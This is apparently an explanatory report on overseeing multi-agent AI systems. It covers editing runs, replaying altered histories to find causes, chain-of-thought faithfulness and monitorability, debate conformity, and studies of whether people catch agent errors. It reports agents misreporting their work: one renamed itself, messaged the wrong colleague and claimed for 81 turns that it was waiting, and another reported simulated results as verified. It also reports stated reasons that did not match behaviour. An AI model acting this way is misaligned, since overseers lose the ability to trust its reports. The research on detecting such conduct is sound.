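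When a person asks for a change, BoardroomAI turns the request into specific edits and asks for confirmation if the meaning is unclear. It then checks the items that depend on the edit, and goes on to check an item's own dependents only if that item's content, status or support has changed. Finally, it calls on the agents responsible for the affected items. If the change is too broad or the links seem unreliable, the design requires the agents to restart the whole discussion.

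Manivannan first tested the method for finding affected items on 600 computer-generated changes. The graphs had between 64 and 512 items and complete links, and the test used no language model. In all 600 cases, the method found the same affected items as a full check. It inspected an average of 14.6% of the items, compared with 59.8% when following every link.

These results depend on complete links. When Manivannan randomly deleted 10% of the links and disabled the option to start again, the method found all the affected items in only 60% of cases. With 30% deleted, it found them all in 24%.

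If the record lacked the link from the analyst's reply to the memo, the software would correct the calculation but leave the promise of $1.76 million in the memo. The treasurer could then be worse off than before, because after making the correction, they would reasonably think the memo included it.

The second test was a pilot with AI agents and 12 invented business decisions. Each case had four options, and a later change altered which one was best. Selective re-running kept every unaffected item and redid 62% of all items. It produced a valid new decision in six cases and abstained in the other six. A single agent reached a valid decision in all 12 cases, as did teams that redid the whole discussion.

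The abstentions happened because the agent making the final decision did not receive enough of the unchanged material, such as the limits and criteria the decision had to satisfy. Missing links were not the cause, since the software had correctly identified what was out of date. The same would happen if the bus writer received the new total without the reliability research. Manivannan proposes always including the relevant constraints, criteria, remaining options, risks and sources, but has not yet tested this.

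Abstaining is safer than inventing a recommendation, but someone then has to run the full discussion. In the pilot, selective re-running reduced specialist agent runs by only 11%. For a six-step memo, its main benefit is probably a clean comparison between the old and new versions.

### Why an edit may not work as intended

Software can ensure that the analyst receives the new prompt, but not that the analyst follows it, because the other text the analyst receives also influences its answer. If an old message still contains the $18,000 figure, the analyst may use it again.

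After several failed edits, one participant in the AGDebugger study added an instruction in capital letters not to summarise the whole page. The two participants who succeeded had both changed messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit can have less effect because the model may pay more attention to earlier messages.

Chance makes it harder to tell whether an edit worked. In one of PROTEA's tests, Kawamura and colleagues took a system that writes incident tickets and ran it three times without changing any prompts. Its score averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.11. A slightly better score after one edit could therefore be luck, so a fair test would compare several runs with the old prompt and several with the new one.

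*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a shared written instruction on a larger scale. A manager agent and eight coding agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. On average, the teams' programs caught fewer cases than programs written by a single agent.

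In one version of the experiment, the manager first wrote a safety specification for the whole program and gave it to every coder. In another, the team also had a safety lead, a coder with the authority to fix problems in anyone's work. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. They repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles, and measured safety as the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

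The table shows the change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team:

| Model | Sepsis: specification | Sepsis: specification and safety lead | News: specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +53.5 | +84.2 | −3.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | +15.8 | +29.0 | +8.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +5.3 | +19.1 | +8.8 |
| Opus 4.1 | +10.5 | +10.9 | +8.5 |

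The specification usually helped, but its effect varied widely. With Mythos Preview, it greatly improved the sepsis program but had no useful effect on the news program, so the gain on the first task was a poor predictor of the gain on the second.

In the sepsis task, the specification did not make the agents more likely to test the finished program or discover missed cases. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious about their own part. The safety lead helped differently, by making one agent responsible for the whole program. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap between the team and a single agent.

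All five models in the experiment came from Anthropic. An agent wrote the specification, so the experiment did not test edits by people. But a person who adds a rule to every agent's prompt is doing something similar. If the treasurer told all four bus agents to "question every assumption", the agents might write more cautiously without looking up the electricity price.

A number is easier to check than a general instruction. The treasurer can look for $24,000 in the new cost table and redo the multiplication. The vendor could also remove the price from the prompt and have ordinary software calculate the total from a figure the treasurer enters. The writer might still misreport the total, but the calculation would follow the edit exactly.

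### When the person's edit is wrong

An edit can also take effect exactly as intended without making the memo more accurate. Suppose electricity will actually cost $21,000 per bus a year. The city would then save $320,000 by buying electric buses. The original memo overstated the result by $1.44 million, and the treasurer's version understates it by the same amount. The treasurer has replaced one unsupported number with another, and the memo now shows a loss on a purchase that would save money.

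The agents may not catch an error in a person's edit. The critic did not flag the vendor's $18,000 figure, and there is no obvious reason it would flag a figure from the person directing it.

People can also misjudge what an agent can do. In the AGDebugger study, some participants asked the web agent to visit several sites before replying. These edits failed because the agent could handle only one task per instruction.

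A decision-maker could misuse editing by trying one price after another until the memo recommends the buses they already wanted. A record of human edits would reveal this only if it included the abandoned attempts and their results.

In BoardroomAI's design, the system records a person's approval of a claim but does not count it as evidence. Under this rule, the $24,000 would remain an unsupported assumption until someone attached a source, such as a quote from the electric utility.

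## Does the recorded deliberation show what caused the output?

A complete record of the bus memo includes the critic's challenge and the analyst's reply, and a reader could easily take that exchange for the reason the memo came out as it did. But this assumes three things:

- The critic sent a challenge about how long the buses last.
- The analyst received it.
- The challenge changed the memo.

The record can show that the critic sent the message and that the analyst's next prompt contained it, but not that the message changed the memo, because the writer might have written the same memo without it.

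Anyone can check what influenced a result produced by ordinary arithmetic. Replacing $18,000 with $24,000 turns the saving into a loss, so the electricity price matters to the total. The recommendation is harder to explain, because no formula connects the texts the writer received (its own prompt, the reliability research and the analyst's reply) to the words "buy electric".

### Removing a message and repeating the run

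Finding out whether a message mattered takes an experiment. Someone returns the agents to the moment before they received it, removes or alters it, lets them continue, and compares the results with runs that kept the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should offer this kind of evidence. They describe four ways to alter the history:

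- correct an error in it;
- keep a message word for word but attribute it to a different source;
- replace a message with neutral text of the same length;
- insert an error, an outdated value or a summary.

Such tests are still rare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two language models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found one paper that restored a run partway through and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

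Random variation makes the comparison harder. Suppose the writer recommends electric buses in 70% of runs, whether or not the critic objects. One run with the objection and one without would still produce different recommendations 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the treasurer would conclude that the critic had changed the outcome. Even with ten runs of each kind, chance would often produce a gap of 20 percentage points.

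Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show how to allow for this. They let agents handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports in a simulated online shop. When an agent failed, another model read the whole run, chose one step and proposed a different action for it. Software then restored the shop to its state before that step and let the original agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the old one. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

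$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes with the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the old action}}{5}$$

The runs with the old action are essential because, without them, a useless correction could have looked like a partial success. When the researchers picked a step at random and repeated the agent's original action, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of the continuations.

In one case, an agent failed to send a customer a proper e-mail about compensation for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure replaced the e-mail. The agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one of five when it sent its original message. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five attempts when the refund was left alone.

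Restoring the earlier state can also go wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final result was the same every time, so it is unclear how much these differences matter in practice. If another company hosts the model, the vendor may not be able to control the randomness and would have to compare groups of runs.

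### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Reading the agents' stated reasons would take much less work than repeating runs. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. A stated reason is faithful if it influenced the output.

In the standard test, which dates from 2023, researchers add a cue that favours one answer, such as a hint, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, they look for the cue in the written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two other kinds of test. One alters parts of the reasoning to see whether the model still gets the answer, and the other rewords it to see whether the exact phrasing mattered. Each of the three kinds of test detects a different problem.

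*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models generally revealed that they had used a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 downloadable models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

A hint planted in a question is also an unusual situation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain that age was decisive. The observer, which is another model, then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

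$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points that were possible, a gain of 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger model. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

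But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men because swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

So it is better to treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the writer recommends electric buses "because they save money", its recommendation should change when the saving becomes a loss. The treasurer can enter $24,000 and see whether the recommendation changes.

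The models in that study date from 2025, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning had become less useful for detecting problems, and some tests suggested it was less faithful than an earlier model's. Anthropic kept finding unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less of it in more powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. None of the three published a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and they measured different things, so their models can't be ranked from these disclosures.

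The city might not get the reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reason to withhold the raw text, because competitors could train their own models on it.

### What agents report about their own work

Agents can also describe how they worked together. In November 2026, Okada, Garg and colleagues tested whether such descriptions match what the agents did (*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 2026). They created 800 agents from one model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave each a cautious, neutral or bold attitude to risk, and paired them.

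The agents played a foraging game with nine locations. Locations further out offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent first played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a location and predicted its partner's choice. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally. Afterwards, each agent divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

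Both people and agents shifted towards their partner's choices. Among people, the bolder partner shifted more, while among agents the more cautious partner did. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable response to it.

People and agents both claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though agents did so less. People who gave their partner's results more weight showed less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). For agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore almost no guide to how it had compromised. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

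The study tested only one model, with personalities assigned by prompt. The correlation among people is also weak, so asking human committee members to divide the credit might not reveal much about their compromises either.

An agent's report on its work can also leave out something the reader needs to know. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Someone who read only those reports would not know that the question went to the wrong person. In the bus example, the analyst might fail to open the utility's price list, use $18,000 instead and never mention the problem.

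### Does debate change answers through argument?

Designers add a critic agent hoping that good objections will improve the result. But if the agents end up agreeing, they may have learned from an argument, followed the majority, or changed their answers after more thought.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three copies of a model on up to 2,400 questions to separate the effect of communication from that of extra thinking. In the debate condition, the copies read one another's answers and reasoning before answering again. In the comparison condition, each copy reconsidered its own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others'.

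The researchers then looked at cases where an agent changed its answer. They interrupted the agent after it had read the other agents' messages but before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to choose an answer. The table shows how often this early choice matched the answer the agent later gave.

| Model | After reading the other agents | After reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
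| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In at least about half of these changes, the agent had apparently settled on its new answer before writing the explanation in the transcript. Such an explanation may still be sound, but it did not lead the agent to the answer.

The other agents' arguments did have an effect. Another agent's reasoning without its final answer shifted Qwen's preference more than twice as far as the answer alone. All three models gave more weight to the same message when the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier opinion. They also responded more to a stated track record than to a professor's title. If the vendor's prompt introduces the critic as unreliable, a good objection may have little effect.

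When two agents started with one answer and the third with another, and all three ended up agreeing, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often a lone dissenter gave in during a standard debate, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B. Dissenters who were right adopted the majority's wrong answer in 22.5–51.4% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Dissenters who were wrong adopted the right answer in 65.2–79.3%. Conformity alone doesn't explain these results, because dissenters gave in more often when the majority was right, but many still abandoned correct answers.

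Batra and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over a vote on the initial answers, and the smallest of these gains could be chance. Compared with agents that reconsidered alone, debating agents were all wrong together more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. The researchers also estimated how many independent opinions the three agents were worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

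Here $\rho$ measures how strongly the agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. If it is 0, three agents count as three opinions, and if it is 1, they count as one. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 opinions after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

In other debates, agents rarely change their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that agents kept their initial choice in 92.2–96.6% of cases. Even when the researchers forced one agent to disagree, the agents receiving its messages changed their choice only 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. Forced opposition did make one model more conciliatory in its wording and weaken its endorsement of its earlier statement, but its answer mostly stayed the same.

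The studies used different models and questions, and Batra and colleagues tested only small models, so the studies' figures may not apply to the bus system. Even so, the findings show that it is risky to infer a debate's effect from its tone. The analyst could praise the critic's point and change nothing, or adopt the critic's view before writing any reasons for it.

### Finding the step responsible for a failure

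If the bus purchase goes wrong, the city will want to know which agent made the mistake. Research on this question mostly starts from *Who&When*, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. Early methods found the right step in only 25.5% of cases in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* later introduced a small model trained for this task, which outperformed much larger general models by up to 18.18%.

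The results were poor partly because the original logs contained each agent's output but not its input. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They collected 220 failures with complete records and varied how much of each record they gave to a diagnosing model, which was also given the correct answer to the task.

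| What the diagnosing model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, agents' settings and system design | 56% | 19% |
| All of this plus each agent's inputs | 66% | 30% |
| The full record and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

The inputs accounted for most of the difference, which is a strong reason to record each agent's exact prompt. Even with everything available, the model named the wrong step two-thirds of the time.

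Which agent is responsible also depends on how responsibility is defined. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to that later agent. So if the critic was supposed to check the analyst's assumptions, the critic would be responsible for the bus error, even though the vendor put the $18,000 in the analyst's prompt. This rule may help a developer improve the critic, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who owes the city money.

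Some high scores also mean little, because a method can earn them without reading anything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time in their data. They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the point at which success became impossible, and only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing a task it could still have completed. The missing search for an electricity price is similar, because the agents could have run it at any time before the writer finished the memo.

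One way to get more reliable answers is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a certain point and then inserted an error, which produced 12,326 failures. *ReplayRCA* tests whether a correction works instead of relying on labels. Of its 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, raising the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the comparison runs, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures.

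When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. A correction can also succeed without addressing the original cause. For example, correcting the memo's total leaves the $18,000 in the prompt.

Sometimes no agent is responsible for a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the original *Who&When* logs and found that 26 of the 58 failures in one part of the dataset involved a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators still blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25.

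### Which parts of the record deserve most trust?

The record can still be useful. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of the runs with such evidence, no agent acted on it. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. A person could use such evidence without knowing why the agents had ignored it. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model annotated the runs and no person has systematically checked its annotations.

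The parts of a record that deserve most trust are those that software captured independently of the agents' own accounts, and that someone can compare with an outside source:

| Part of the record | What it can establish | How to check further |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and other inputs | What the agent received | Compare them with the vendor's saved versions |
| Tool results and retrieved documents | What a search or calculation returned | Open the source or repeat the calculation |
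| Messages between agents | What one agent told another | Look for evidence behind each claim |
| Stated reasons | Which reasons the agent gave | Change the factor it named and repeat the run several times |
| An agent's report on its own work | What the agent chose to mention | Compare it with the files and tool results |

A tool result can be wrong, for example if a website lists an outdated price, but the treasurer can check the price with the utility. There is no outside source that can confirm whether the critic's message influenced the writer's output.

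The bus memo's inputs and tool results are enough to show that the $18,000 has no source. The treasurer can reject the total for that reason, even if the critic and the analyst sound convincing.

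## Do people catch more errors when they can inspect the agents' work?

To reject the bus memo's total, the treasurer has to notice that the $18,000 has no source, and access to the agents' work does not guarantee this. In recent experiments, a clear display helped people understand what an agent had done and often made them more confident. It less reliably helped them judge the result correctly, and a lot depended on how easily they could check the doubtful part.

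### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people could find errors made by Magentic-UI, the web-browsing system with an editable plan. The system shows a trace of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

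They began by giving participants three tasks to run at the same time. Participants could watch the agent, take over the browser, change the plan and try again. The results were still often wrong:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

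These numbers leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

The one failed pizza order also called for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price in six attempts and estimated it instead. This error was much like the one in the bus memo. Three participants noticed it, but none of them found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

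Everyone in this study had the trace, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without it. The participants were also busy with several tasks, as they might be at work. They did not always agree on what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes but considered that good enough.

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished run. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. They imagined that they had given the agent a question and come back to find an answer, and had to decide whether it was correct. They saw one of the following, with the full trace also available:

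- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots;
- a list of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

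When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart helps people judge a plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a web page or start from a bad number. The bus memo's plan would look sensible in a flowchart. The list of assumptions could include the electricity price, but only if whoever made the list recognised the price as an assumption.

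The researchers made all the displays by hand, so the study doesn't show that software could produce equally good lists. The percentages for wrong answers also correspond to only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display came with its own questions, including just two with wrong answers. If the errors shown with the flowchart were harder to spot, the flowchart would look worse than it is.

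There is a little more evidence for listing assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways to make people scrutinise an AI's plan for a writing task. An exercise based on assumptions had some advantage in accuracy, but not a consistent one.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into a new interface and compared that interface with a copy of Magentic-UI's normal display. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant part of the trace. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that something contradicted the requirement.

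The 12 participants were new to the research. Each judged eight answers, four with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three displays.

They reported the differences as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. A saving of 40 seconds is impressive if everyone takes about the same time, and less so if some people take two minutes and others take six. The measure they used, Hedges' *g*, is

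$$g = J \times \frac{\text{average with new interface} - \text{average with old interface}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures the variation, and $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so:

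$$g \approx 0.97 \times \frac{229.6 - 270.8}{61.7} \approx -0.65$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The minus sign means the new interface was faster.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
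| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval gives a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For time and accuracy, the interval includes zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to either. For confidence, the interval only just excludes zero. The time saving also shrinks to −0.29 when all answers count, including those participants misjudged.

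Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the other. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so both extra correct judgments were about answers that were right. The new interface therefore did not help this group catch more errors, and those who missed an error while using it were more confident that there was none.

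The green ticks may be part of the reason. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick, which made the agent's mistake more convincing to the user. Many participants also concentrated on what was easy to verify, as a treasurer would by checking the multiplication in the bus memo. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, and participants often missed errors in other parts of the process.

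Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. The effect of checklists on confidence is also uncertain, because there were 11 missed errors per interface, some of them by the same people. The effect is worrying enough to test again with a larger group.

### Hidden defects in code

Software should be a favourable case for inspection, because people can run a program as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and contained a "silent" defect that passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read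 and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to write a program that adds up a customer's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, and a sensible test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the program would return the full charge.

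Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Most people therefore did check, but many of their checks could not have revealed the problem. Some asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't realise what it meant.

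After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from realising that the study contained traps.

Python skill also seemed to matter, more so than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

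A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the latter group.

Everyone could inspect the code, so the study doesn't measure how much inspection helped. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Still, most of the silent defects remained even though the participants had complete access to a short program.

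### With and without the reasoning

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what access to an AI's work contributes by withholding it from some of their 125 participants, all high-school graduates. Each participant judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers chose questions that participants could follow but probably not solve, and paid 25 cents for each correct judgment.

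Everyone saw the AI's answer. One group of 25 saw nothing else. The other four groups, also of 25, each saw one type of additional text:

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
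| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong ones about as often. The trace therefore helped them recognise good work but not catch errors. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their table does not support this.

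The one-sided explanation fits the researchers' conclusion better, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. Participants rated this explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the explanation afterwards. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but they still accepted almost half of those answers. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on roughly 100 judgments, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

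*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about tutoring, and both groups made more wrong decisions when an AI's wrong suggestion came with written reasoning. Tutors given a wrong suggestion made the wrong decision 66% of the time if they saw only the suggestion, and 75% if they also saw the reasoning. For online workers, the figure rose from about 76% to 80%. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions.

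Sources may be more useful than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment summarised by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies in the model's response. Readers can compare an answer with a source, but an explanation is usually more text from the same system.

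### Understanding a trace is easier than judging a result

The clearest success for a better display is VibeTrace (Yan, Lei and colleagues, *From Watching to Steering*, 2026). The tool turns a coding agent's log into a diagram of linked steps and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, using the diagram for half and ordinary logs for the rest.

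Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram, in an average of 44 seconds. With the logs, they answered 76% correctly and took about 100 seconds. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

But the questions were about the trace, such as what the agent had done, where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, but the treasurer doesn't. Such a diagram would not show the $18,000 in red, because every step of the bus calculation ran normally. Yan and colleagues also built the tool they tested. Their results are good evidence that it helps people investigate a known failure, which is what a city would need after a bad purchase.

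Appearance is a poor guide to which format best helps people check an AI's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short pieces of reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the pieces. Depending on the format, participants found the faulty step 52% to 96% of the time and reported an error in correct reasoning 8% to 21% of the time.

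Participants most often preferred the format that set out a plan and then carried it out. With it, they located 57% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the correct examples. With a plain sequence of steps, which fewer people preferred, they located 96% of the errors and raised false alarms on 8% of the correct examples. The examples averaged only about four steps, and each person judged just a few, so the exact ranking may not hold for long agent runs. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose a display by asking users which one they like.

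Something missing is probably harder to notice than something wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted different kinds of flaws into a model's written reasoning. Participants missed the flaw and still reported high reliance on the model in 27.5% of trials when a step was left out, compared with 14.5% when the reasoning contained a contradiction. The bus memo's flaw is also an omission.

### When checking is possible and cheap

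Researchers had seen a similar pattern with older kinds of AI. In a 2021 experiment led by Gagan Bansal, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

A 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone. This comparison is demanding. If a person alone is right 70% of the time and an AI alone 90%, a team that is right 85% of the time counts as a failure, even though the AI's help made the person more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as a reason to design the human side of agent systems carefully.

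Other studies found that explanations can reduce overreliance. Lim and colleagues take from this work that explanations help only when people can verify the answer (Fok and Weld, 2024), and that people verify only when the effort is low enough (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023).

Seeing an agent's work helps people catch an error if it lets them check the doubtful part, and if checking takes less effort than they are willing to spend. Together, these two conditions explain most of the newer results.

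Most participants could read the reasoning on the science questions but could not tell whether it was sound. Those who said they knew the answer immediately correctly judged 80% of the answers shown without reasoning, compared with 47% among those who said they could not solve the question. In the web-agent studies, participants could check almost anything, but checking could take as long as doing the task. With VibeTrace, people could quickly find a failed step.

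In the coding study, running a test with a refund takes seconds, but a participant first has to think of it. Checking therefore also takes the effort of working out what to check, and a long trace can make that harder.

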